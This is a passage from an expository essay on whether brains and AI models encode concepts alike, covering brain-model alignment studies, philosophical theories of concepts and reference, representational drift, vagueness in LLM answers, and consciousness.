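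By both methods, the caption vectors matched activity across the higher visual areas, which respond to objects and scenes rather than to edges and spots of light. Vectors for whole captions matched this activity better than a list of the objects in the photograph or the caption's nouns or verbs alone. The team then trained image networks to produce the caption vector from the photograph. Although these networks trained on only about 48,000 images, they matched brain activity better than otherwise identical networks trained to name the objects, and better than 13 other leading models in nearly every comparison.

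Doerig and colleagues conclude that the brain turns a scene into something like the vector a language model computes from a description of the scene, and that the match depends on how the model combines the words. The evidence that combining the words matters is mixed. When they scrambled the words in the captions, the vectors hardly changed (the correlation with the originals was 0.91). *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* reports that language models already match visual cortex at their first layer, before they have done much combining, and that how well a model matches at that layer almost completely predicts how well it matches at later layers (r = 0.97). Much of the match may therefore reflect which things are in the scene.

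A language model that has never processed an image can't be following the same procedure as a visual system that starts from light on the retina. The result therefore shows that two systems can arrive at similar distances through very different procedures, which matters for interpreting all such comparisons. Researchers used to attribute matches between image networks and brains to both having learned to recognise objects. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) treats the success of text-only models as a challenge to that explanation. It also reports that captions written by AI systems often predict brain activity better than captions written by people.

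Averaging captions is a concern for fuzzy concepts. If three people call an object a cup and two call it a bowl, the average vector lies between the two words, so a good match for that photograph could reflect disagreement among the writers. The study may also have favoured the language model in two ways. MPNet's developers had tuned it to give similar vectors to different captions of the same photograph, and the people in the scanner, who had to say whether they had seen each photograph before, may have been silently describing the scenes.

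### The odd one out

Several groups have studied which properties of objects make two systems agree or disagree. They start with a task in which each system chooses which of three objects is least like the others. Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, used 4.7 million such choices made by over 12,000 people about pictures of 1,854 everyday objects. They then collected a similar number from ChatGPT-3.5, which received written descriptions, and from Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which received the pictures.

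From each set of choices, a program computed 66 weights for every object, one per dimension. It scored each pair of objects by multiplying their weights on each dimension and adding up the products, and it adjusted the weights until the pairs with high scores were the ones that people or models put together. Suppose there are only two dimensions, "animal" and "flies", and that a robin and a bat both have weights of (1.5, 1) while a penguin has (1.5, 0). The robin and the bat score 3.25 as a pair, and each scores 2.25 with the penguin. The exponential formula that turns a language model's scores into probabilities then gives the penguin a 58 percent chance of being the odd one out, and the robin and the bat 21 percent each.

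The dimensions were easy to name and included food, vehicles and animals. Du and colleagues counted 38 of the 66 as common to people and both models, though a correlation of only 0.2 was enough for a dimension to count as shared. People's choices yielded dimensions for white, red and black, but the models' choices did not. The models more often split broad kinds into narrower ones, such as fruit and vegetables.

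To compare the dimensions with the brain, the team estimated where the photographs in the Natural Scenes Dataset fell on each one. When they compared distances, ChatGPT-3.5's dimensions matched brain activity about 60 percent as well as the people's dimensions did, and Gemini's about 85 percent as well. With linear prediction, the figures rose to about 90 percent for ChatGPT-3.5 and nearly 100 percent for Gemini, most likely because the models' dimensions contain much of the right information but weight it differently from the brain. Part of the match may come from the programs that estimated the photographs' positions, since the models had never judged those photographs.

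Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, examined what a single score leaves out. They compared the same human choices with 20 million choices simulated from VGG-16, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand classes. The distances reconstructed from the two sets of choices correlated at 0.55, which they call moderate. But most of the dimensions behind people's choices concerned meaning, such as being food, while the network's more often concerned appearance or a mixture of the two. Four other networks showed the same bias, though it was weaker in CLIP, which had learned to match images with text.

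Even the dimensions that seemed to correspond differed on less obvious cases. People and VGG-16 both had a dimension for animals, and both gave high weights to the most obvious animals. But the network gave very low weights to some pictures of animals and high weights to cages and wire mesh, perhaps because these often appear around animals in photographs. Many good overall scores could conceal the same kind of disagreement. The network also often picked the same odd one out as people but based its choice on different dimensions, so matching choices are weak evidence of matching concepts.

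Networks and brains also respond differently to particular kinds of picture. In human brain scans, the face area responds about as strongly to animal faces as to human ones, and the place area responds less to a scene when there are people in it. *Category-selectivity in ANNs differs systematically from human fMRI responses* reports that network units that respond most strongly to faces or places showed neither pattern.

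### Making networks more like people

In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) changed networks to fit people's judgments. They first adjusted one large image network until it predicted which of three photographs people chose as the odd one out. They then used it to label ten million new sets of three photographs, and trained other networks to reproduce the labels. The labels were probabilities, so the networks also learned which choices were close.

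The team tested the retrained networks on new human judgments of three kinds. Before the training, the networks did worst with photographs from broadly different categories, agreeing with the majority of people in 36 to 57 percent of cases, where guessing would give 33 percent. One network placed lizards near plants and fruit with similar colours or textures. After the training, agreement rose to between 66 and 69 percent, higher than the 62 percent agreement among people, which is possible because a majority answer is steadier than any individual's. With photographs from a single category, the networks improved to about 59 to 63 percent, a little below the human figure of 66 percent.

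The "class boundary" test measured whether a network separates clear members of neighbouring classes. Each set had two photographs from one class and one from another, and every photograph had a definite label. Networks trained to name objects or match images with text already agreed with people in 82 to 94 percent of these cases. This test sounds the most relevant to fuzzy concepts, but it included no images like the blends exactly between two cats in Roy's experiment with monkeys.

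The team's measure of uncertainty comes closer. They assumed that people take longer over choices they are less sure of, and compared response times with how evenly balanced a network's similarities were across the three pairs. For broadly different categories, the two were at best weakly related before the training (correlations from about 0 to 0.18) and clearly related afterwards (about 0.5). A network can therefore learn to produce more evenly balanced similarities for choices that people find hard. However, Muttenthaler and colleagues note that a single choice doesn't reveal how unsure the person was. They estimated uncertainty with a statistical model fitted to the choices of thousands of people, so their estimates could partly reflect disagreement between people who were each sure of their choice.

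### Do large networks converge?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that networks trained on different data for different purposes are becoming more alike as they grow more capable. They suggested that the networks are all approaching the statistical structure of the world that produced their data, and called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's idea of a single reality behind appearances. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) describes two of the reasons to expect this: training tends to favour simple solutions, and fewer representations work for many tasks than for a single task.

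The main evidence was that, as image networks and language models get larger, they increasingly place the same items near each other. To measure this, a researcher lists each item's nearest neighbours in both networks and counts how many appear on both lists. In the table above, this would show that network A differs from the brain, because the robin's nearest neighbour is the penguin in the brain and the bat in network A. But the measure ignores how far away the neighbours are, so the penguin would still be the robin's nearest neighbour whether the bat was 2.1 units away or 9.

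In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) argued that the usual similarity scores rise with network size even when the networks don't match more closely. After they corrected for this, most of the convergence in overall structure disappeared. Larger networks still shared more neighbours, but the distances to those neighbours were no more similar.

Two later papers dispute part of this. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that the agreement extends beyond close neighbours to the overall arrangement of the items, but weakens as the test requires a closer match in the actual distances. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trace the disappearance of overall convergence to the correction, which can remove the effect when researchers apply it to the best score among many layers. They consider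 overall convergence an open question.

For concepts with fuzzy boundaries, the distances matter most. Two networks can agree that a bookend's closest neighbours are a shelf and a paperweight, while one places it very close to the shelf and the other places it halfway between the two. Both Gröger's team and *What Converges* found the least convergence in distances, so even if the hypothesis is right about neighbours, it gives little reason to expect networks to treat borderline cases alike.

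One version of the hypothesis includes brains. If brains and networks are approaching the same representation, more capable networks should match brains better, as *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) points out. *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that larger models do match brain activity better. But a match can improve with size and still level off well short of agreement. Networks also learn from text and photographs that people made, so they may pick up human ways of sorting things, whether or not these reflect divisions in the world itself. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that some of the measured agreement may come from accidental correlations, and that agreement would not by itself establish a single underlying reality.

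### A graded series for brains and networks

The odd-one-out task requires people and models to choose an object, and Gemini was instructed to make its best guess about any object it did not recognise. The people in the Natural Scenes Dataset did not have to identify what they saw. To compare how brains and networks treat borderline cases, researchers would need to show people and networks the same graded series and let both answer "unclear".

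The series could have six drawings that change in equal steps from a cup to a bowl. People would view them in a scanner while watching only for repeated drawings, then label each one "cup", "bowl" or "unclear" in a later session. An AI model that accepts images would get the same drawings and options, and the researchers would record its internal vectors and the probability it gives each answer.

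The usual scores would not be enough to interpret the results. Suppose a brain region does not respond to the first three drawings and responds fully to the last three, while a number in the network rises evenly from 1 to 6 across the six drawings. The region has a sharp boundary and the network has none, but linearly predicting the region's response from that number would still give a correlation of 0.88. Comparing the distances between drawings would give 0.65, higher than the 0.55 that Mahner and colleagues found for VGG-16.

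The researchers should instead compare the five steps between neighbouring drawings, as Freedman's team did with cats and dogs, to see whether one step accounts for most of the change in response. A second series, such as a shallow bowl that gradually becomes wider, would show how much the responses change when only the shape does. Neurons that each switch abruptly could still produce gradual steps in a scan, so recordings from patients with implanted electrodes would be a useful check.

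The analysis would also have to treat each person separately, because an average over people with sharp boundaries in different places could match a graded network better than any one of them does. It would then judge the network's difference from each person against the usual difference between two people.

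## What it would mean if brains and AI encode concepts differently

"7" and "VII" look different but stand for the same number, so a physical difference between brains and AI systems doesn't by itself show that their concepts differ. Some philosophers think two systems share a concept only if their internal states relate to one another in the same way, while others think those states have to refer to the same things in the world.

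### Positions in a space

The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that a concept is a region in a space of possible brain states. Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, describe his simplified example, a space for faces. Each dimension is a feature that affects how alike two faces look, such as nose width, and faces that look alike lie close together. On this view, two people have similar concepts if the concepts occupy similar positions in their spaces.

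Fodor and Lepore, who first attacked Churchland's theory in 1992, object that positions can be compared only within one space, and that people's spaces differ. If one person believes Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and another has never heard of Guadalajara, only the first person's space has a dimension for nearness to Guadalajara. The theory then does not determine how similar their concepts of Nebraska are. The problem is at least as bad if each neuron is a dimension, because no two brains have the same neurons and an AI system has none.

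Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, replied that the dimensions needn't match if the distances between concepts do. In the imaginary brain with three neurons, the bookend was about 24 units from the chair and 32 from the cucumber, and the chair and the cucumber were 50 apart. A second brain with two neurons, and so only two dimensions, could represent the chair as (0, 0), the bookend as (21, 13) and the cucumber as (50, 0), which keeps all three distances the same to within one unit.

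Laakso and Cottrell tested the idea on small networks that learned to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Each network received the samples in one of four encodings, which they compare to the sensory systems of four species. They trained five networks on each encoding, calculated the distances between samples in each network's middle layer, and correlated these distances across networks. The correlations were above 0.87 for networks with the same encoding. For networks with different encodings, they were above 0.8 among three of the encodings and somewhat lower if one network had used the fourth, which just numbered the samples in order.

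The figures make this support look stronger than it is. Two of the encodings had nearly the same distances between samples before any training. All the networks also learned the same five labels, so each had to separate reds from blues, and such large distances dominate a correlation. The numbered encoding is a better test because its distances were almost unrelated to the others', but the samples were numbered in order of colour, which gave the network a hint. The experiment shows that systems that have learned the same category boundaries can arrive at similar spaces. It doesn't cover systems with different boundaries, such as a person and a model that disagree about what counts as FURNITURE.

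Fodor and Lepore rejected the reply, arguing that it compared the wrong spaces. Each dimension of a brain's space is how strongly one neuron fires, whereas a dimension of meaning is a property such as heaviness. A match in firing shows a match in meaning only if the two correspond, which they say nobody has established. They add that even a match between spaces of meaning can mislead. Suppose two people place rocks identically on three dimensions (hard to soft, black to white, and heavy to light), but one of them also has a dimension for how alive things are, and thinks rocks are more alive than turtles. Their concepts of a rock match on every dimension they share, but are hardly the same concept.

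Comparing all the distances would still reveal the disagreement in this last example, because the person who thinks that rocks are lively will place them closer to turtles. This leaves open how large a difference is compatible with having the same concept.

Goldstone and Rogosky (2002), in *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems*, avoid setting a similarity limit by asking which concepts correspond. John's ALLIGATOR may be similar to Joan's CROCODILE, but the two do not correspond, because John's CROCODILE is a better match for Joan's. Their program matches items across two systems using only the distances between items within each system.

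Goldstone and Rogosky tested whether a program could match items across two systems using only the distances between items within each system. They scattered items at random on a plane, copied them, and moved each copy by a small random amount. When the shifts had a standard deviation of 0.3 percent, the program matched every item correctly in fewer than half of its attempts with three items, but in 92 percent with fifteen, because more items make each one's set of distances more distinctive. When the shifts doubled to 0.6 percent, the figure for fifteen items fell to 17 percent. People surely differ from one another, and from models, by more than this, so distances alone are unlikely to pair a person's concepts with a model's. However, Goldstone and Rogosky also found that distances and outside information, such as perception or labels, strengthen each other.

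Researchers also have to decide which aspects of the distances between representations count. Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024) observe in *The topology and geometry of neural representations* that some differences between individual brains don't correspond to differences in computation, so they develop comparisons that rely less on exact distances and more on the general shape of the arrangement. This makes sense for clear cases, but for a borderline case such as a bookend, the exact distance may be what matters.

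Two systems could have exactly the same distances between items and still disagree about whether bookends are furniture. In the imaginary brain, a fourth neuron could respond to the others with either a sudden jump or a gradual rise, which made the boundary of FURNITURE sharp or fuzzy without moving any item. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that meaning comes from conceptual role, defined by how a system's internal states relate to one another, and that language models probably capture important aspects of meaning in this way. A concept's role presumably includes the steps from a bookend's vector to a judgment about whether it is furniture, so on this view a difference in boundary is at least a small difference in meaning.

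### What the words refer to

Other philosophers think two people's concepts can match even if everything inside the two people differs. Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is exactly like Earth except that the clear liquid in its rivers is a different chemical, XYZ. In 1750, nobody could have told XYZ from water. A person on Earth and an exact double on Twin Earth would have had the same ideas about "water", but Putnam argued that one was talking about H2O and the other about XYZ. He concluded that what a word refers to depends partly on the speaker's surroundings.

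The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content* describes a similar argument by Tyler Burge about how other speakers influence what a person's beliefs are about. Jane believes she has arthritis in her thigh, because she does not know that arthritis affects only the joints. Burge says her belief is about arthritis, and false, because her community uses "arthritis" to mean a disease of the joints. If the same Jane had grown up where people also used the word for thigh complaints, her belief would have been about a different condition, and true.

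In Burge's example, Jane and her doctor share the concept of arthritis, although they have very different information about it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls the stored information a "conception" and reserves "concept" for the representation that refers to the thing. A person's brain and a language model could therefore have different conceptions of furniture but the same concept, if their representations referred to the same category.

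Whether a machine can refer to anything is disputed. If Jane can think about arthritis because she relies on a community that uses the word, a chatbot that learned the word from the same community and accepts correction may be able to do so too. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in 2024 that the words in a model's training text have histories that connect them to things in the world, and that this may be enough for the model's words to refer to those things.

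Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, objects that a word's history cannot by itself determine what the word refers to. Wherever people used the word "water" in the presence of H2O, oxygen was present too, so the history doesn't explain why "water" refers to H2O and not to oxygen. In Saul Kripke's account of names, each speaker intends to use the name for the same thing as the person they learned it from. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues that large language models (LLMs) cannot have the right kinds of intentions, and that deferring to other speakers cannot replace those intentions. The paper therefore denies that model outputs have meaning, though it accepts that people can learn true things from them.

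The disagreement is over whether reference requires an intention or only the right kind of dependence on other speakers. A third possibility is that the system's job matters. A medical chatbot can do its job only if it tracks rashes, while a system that just predicts text might need to track only the word "rash". This distinction has become harder to draw, since developers now train most models to do far more than predict text.

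The environment plays a limited role in determining what fuzzy concepts refer to. Chemistry can correct everybody about what water is, at least up to a point. Ostertag quotes the philosopher Michael Weisberg, who notes that a chemist asking for a warm water bath and one studying isotopes will accept different liquids as water. No comparable science settles what "tall" or "furniture" refers to, so the community's use of these words has to, and that use leaves it undecided whether bookends are furniture. A person and a model could then refer to the same category and still disagree about bookends, as two people often do. If so, they can share a concept even if they encode it differently or draw its boundary in different places.

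Not everyone accepts that a thinker's surroundings help determine the content of her thoughts. Tim Crane argues that Jane has the same concept in both communities, because she is disposed to say and do the same things in each. Noam Chomsky thinks that intuitions about such stories contribute little to a science of the mind. In a 2009 survey of academic philosophers, 51 percent accepted or leaned towards the view that surroundings help determine content, 20 percent favoured the opposite view, and the rest gave other answers. For those who think content depends only on what is inside the thinker, evidence about encodings matters much more.

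### The level at which they differ

In the 1960s, Hilary Putnam argued that a mental state such as pain cannot be one particular kind of brain state, because an octopus can presumably feel pain with a brain very different from ours. This is the argument from multiple realisability, which Jerry Fodor extended to psychology in general. Money can be coins or paper, and in Fodor and Lepore's examples, an amplifier can be built from tubes or transistors and a pawn can be wood or plastic. If concepts are like pawns, it makes no difference to a concept whether the system that has it runs on neurons or chips.

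Critics reply that the examples mix two levels of detail. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that people describe the octopus's pain loosely ("the state that makes it avoid harm") but its brain precisely. If we describe pain and brains loosely, octopuses and people may share a brain state as well as a kind of pain, and if we describe both precisely, they may share neither. Lawrence Shapiro added that not every physical difference counts as a different realisation. Two corkscrews that differ only in colour work the same way, but one with a lever and one with a screw mechanism work differently.

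Whether a person and a model share the concept FURNITURE also depends on how precisely the concept is described. If it is described only as including chairs and excluding cucumbers, both can have it while realising it differently. A more precise description would add that people hesitate over bookends and change their minds about them. A model that firmly accepts bookends does not fit this description, so it does not realise the same concept. In Marr's terms, the two systems differ at the computational level, because they give different outputs for the same input. Multiple realisability can make differences in material irrelevant, but not differences in where a concept ends or how sharply.

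Brains and digital computers may differ in the kind of computation they perform as well as in their materials. Gualtiero Piccinini and Sonya Bahar argued in 2013 that neural computation is neither digital nor analog. A digital computer works on strings of discrete digits, and an analog computer works on continuously varying quantities such as voltages. A neuron's pulses are all-or-none, like digits, but what usually matters is their rate and timing, and there is no principled way to read a train of pulses as a string of digits. The rate varies by degrees, like an analog quantity, but the signal is made of separate pulses. If Piccinini and Bahar are right, brains do not literally manipulate strings of symbols the way classical computer programs do.

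A digital chip can represent small differences in how much something resembles furniture at least as finely as a neuron can. Many AI chips store numbers in a 16-bit format that can distinguish at least 128 values between 1 and 2. A neuron that averages about 25 spikes a second but varies from 20 to 30 between trials cannot signal differences nearly that small. An argument that the physical difference between chips and neurons matters to fuzzy concepts therefore needs a reason other than precision.

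It is also hard to tell which brain activity is the concept and which only accompanies it. Weiskopf (2007), in *Concept empiricism and the vehicles of thought*, notes that sorting and reasoning set off widespread activity in both perceptual and non-perceptual systems. A neural state must meet several conditions to count as filling the role of a concept, and being active during the task is not enough. High similarity scores between a brain and a network don't solve this problem, because they can mislead researchers about mechanism, as Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue.

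### Change within one brain

The code in a single brain can change over time even when the animal's surroundings do not, an effect known as representational drift. In 2013, Yaniv Ziv and colleagues followed place cells in the hippocampus of mice over several weeks. The sets of cells active in the same enclosure on any two days overlapped by only 15 to 25 percent, but the shared cells still fired in the same places, which was enough to keep the code accurate.

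In 2021, Carl Schoonover and colleagues found a more drastic change in how a mouse's olfactory cortex responds to smells. The recordings from any given day made it easy to distinguish the smells, but a program trained on the first day's recordings did little better than chance on those from 32 days later. This led the researchers to ask what that area contributes to recognising smells, since another area might hold a more stable code.

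In 2023, Zvi Roth and Elisha Merriam looked for drift in human brain scans from the Natural Scenes Dataset. Responses in the primary visual cortex drifted over many months, mainly because the tissue became more or less responsive overall. The distances between the response patterns for different photographs did not change.

These results make it implausible that two systems need matching neurons to share a concept, because by that standard a person might not have the same concepts they had last month. They also lend some support to Laakso and Cottrell, at least in the visual cortex, where the distances lasted. But smells, places and edges are not everyday concepts, and nobody has followed the neural code for FURNITURE over a year. The code may drift more for borderline items than for clear ones, which would be one explanation for why McCloskey and Glucksberg's students changed so many of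 their answers about borderline items.

Drift also provides a baseline for comparing people with AI. Suppose that the distances between a hundred objects correlate at 0.9 between two scans of the same person months apart, at 0.6 between two people, and at 0.5 between a person and a model. The model would then be almost as similar to a person as another person is. If two people correlated at 0.85 instead, the same 0.5 would suggest that the model's concepts were unusual. Researchers would need a separate baseline for each borderline item, since people differ most on those items.

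### Is a sharper concept a worse one?

If models really do keep guilt further from shame than people do, one could see this as a failure of understanding. Sainsbury counts knowledgeable speakers' unwillingness to draw a boundary as one sign of a vague concept. If knowing how to use "guilt" includes knowing when to hesitate, a system that never hesitates has learned a related but different concept, much like someone who uses "child" to mean "person under eighteen". Sharp categories also discard information. A friend who understands that someone feels mostly guilty but also a little ashamed is better placed to help than one who thinks the feeling is simply guilt.

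Greater knowledge often makes people's concepts sharper. A doctor applies a numerical cut-off for obesity, and nobody concludes that the doctor understands the word less well than a layperson. People also differ in how sharply they draw a word's boundaries. Someone who privately counts only men over 180 cm as tall can talk with others about tall men without trouble, and the others may never notice. These examples suggest that sharpness is one of many ways in which users of a concept vary.

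The doctor's case is convincing mainly because the doctor can also use the word loosely, and doesn't ask for a body mass index when a novelist calls a character obese. An AI system should likewise be judged on whether it can use the looser concept when the context calls for it. All-or-none answers in a single test can't show that it is unable to, since some models have given graded answers in one test and nearly all-or-none answers in another. Stronger evidence that a model lacks the looser concept would be that it never answers "unclear" about bookends, even when invited to, and draws the same line in every context.

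How sharp a concept's boundaries are may also matter less than other things concepts do. The author's reply in *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface* considers whether human thinking depends on combining representations from different special-purpose systems into one picture of a situation. It leaves open whether AI systems will do this soon or are far from being able to. The abstract of the talk *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* suggests that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any naturally intelligent system, and that these patterns may reveal something essential to concepts that earlier research mostly overlooked. If so, a model could match people on every borderline case and still lack something more important.

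### Settling words that people leave open

The practical consequences are clearer for communication. In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) describe what happens when a language model settles on one of a term's several legitimate interpretations, bypassing the ways people normally discuss and contest meanings. They count vagueness as a kind of ambiguity because many terms have both. "Harmful" can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, and even when someone means emotional harm, it is often unclear whether a particular case qualifies.

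In 2023, a new law required an Iowa school district to remove library books that depicted "sex acts". The district used ChatGPT to screen its catalogue instead of reviewing each book by hand. The Bible is a borderline case because some of its passages allude to sex acts. The people who have to decide need a short explanation of why the case is hard, which a yes or no doesn't give them.

People and institutions also settle unclear terms all the time, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that models differ in three ways. The same few systems answer a huge number of people, so any tendency they have affects many of those people. People are more likely to treat a model's polished reply as final than a friend's. And unlike models, courts and medical bodies have recognisable procedures, with named people who give reasons and whose decisions others can appeal.

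Ordinary measures of agreement can fail to show that a model treats borderline cases differently from people. Suppose a website receives 1,000 posts, of which 900 are clearly harmful or clearly harmless and 100 are borderline. Each human moderator handles the clear posts correctly and removes half of the borderline ones, independently of the others. Any two moderators then agree on about 950 posts. A model that removes every borderline post also agrees with each moderator on about 950, so it seems as good as another moderator. But if the model replaces the moderators, the site removes all 100 borderline posts instead of about 50.

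A model may give the same answer every time because it encodes a concept sharply, but a model with a graded concept will do the same if the program always picks the likelier answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that users and institutions often demand a single label, and that training models to seem helpful and confident may also push them toward giving one. And even a model with a very sharp concept of harm could list other interpretations if instructed to. Changing how people use models may therefore help more than changing how models encode concepts.

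The problem also affects how developers train models. In Constitutional AI, a model criticises its own answers against a list of written principles that use words such as "harmful" and "biased". Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite an experiment by He and colleagues in which a panel of models applied Anthropic's principles to the same scenarios. When the principle concerned humanity's benefit, the models disagreed on 85 percent of the scenarios. He and colleagues treat this as inconsistency and suggest making the rules more precise. Gur-Arieh and colleagues take it as a sign that reasonable people could disagree too. They would be more troubled if all the models agreed, because the choice of interpretation would then be invisible.

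There is a good case for precision here, because a model has to either answer a request or refuse it, and users can reasonably want to know in advance which it will do. Sainsbury observes that legal concepts typically need boundaries, as moral ones often do, and that trouble arises when people tie them to concepts without boundaries. For example, "may legitimately be aborted" needs a boundary, but "is a person" does not supply one. Similarly, "must refuse" needs a boundary that "harmful" does not supply, so somebody has to decide where to draw it.

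Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models often have to choose an interpretation to be useful, and object only when the choice does damage. They argue from examples and do not measure how often such damage occurs. Their examples do show that leaving an interpretation open can be useful. Diplomats write loose clauses so that states with different interests can sign the same treaty, and some evidence suggests that removing road markings can reduce accidents, because drivers who are less sure of the rules pay more attention.

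Over time, models could also change what words mean. Researchers already use language models to label posts as "toxic" and then treat the labels as correct. If a community's usage determines what its vague words refer to, as Burge's argument suggests, and people increasingly defer to models about borderline cases, a word's boundary could move to where models draw it. Models' answers about bookends, which are now wrong, would then become correct because the meaning of "furniture" would have changed.

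### Consciousness

Theories of consciousness disagree about whether encodings matter. Functionalists define a mental state by what it does, whatever it is made of, but they differ on how closely two systems have to match to share a mental state. According to global workspace theory, a thought is conscious when the brain makes it available at once to many processes, such as memory, speech and planning. Under this theory, whether an AI system is conscious would depend on whether it broadcasts information in a similar way, regardless of how sharply it separates guilt from shame.

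David Chalmers has defended a more demanding version with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did, so the person's behaviour cannot change. If their experience faded, they would go on sincerely reporting vivid colours while seeing almost none, and Chalmers finds it implausible that a rational person could be so wrong. He concludes that anything with the same detailed organisation as a conscious brain is conscious too. The argument is no evidence for or against consciousness in current AI systems, because they do not copy a brain neuron by neuron and Chalmers does not claim that consciousness requires such a copy.

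Encodings matter more directly to some views about what experiences are like. On these views, part of what it is like to see red is that red resembles orange more than it resembles green, so the distances between a system's states help determine the character of its experience. If an AI system were conscious and its emotions lay further apart than ours, it would presumably feel guilt and shame as more distinct than people do. But we could not tell from the distances whether it felt anything at all.

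Biological views hold that physical form is essential to having a mind. John Searle compared the idea that a program could produce a mind with the idea that a simulated storm could leave us wet. The neuroscientist Anil Seth links consciousness to the way a living body keeps itself alive, which no current AI system has to do. Someone who holds such a view would not be persuaded that a language model was conscious even if it encoded every concept exactly as a brain does. Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, which is neither functionalist nor strictly biological, has a similar implication for today's computers. It ties consciousness to the physical cause-and-effect structure of the hardware, and a conventional chip has almost none of the right kind, whatever program it runs.

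Evidence about encodings can't show which of these theories is right, because all of them are compatible with the same measurements. Another reason for caution is that some of the encoding researchers would look for in an AI system occurs in animals and people without consciousness of what it encodes. Neurons in the temporal cortex of monkeys respond selectively to faces and objects even under anaesthesia, and people recognise the word "nurse" faster after "doctor" has flashed by too briefly for them to notice.

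Encoding the concept of a feeling is also different from having the feeling. Someone who has never had a migraine can have the concept MIGRAINE, recognise borderline cases between a migraine and an ordinary headache, and hesitate over them as a neurologist would. A model that encoded MIGRAINE just as that person does would have the same concept, also without having the feeling.
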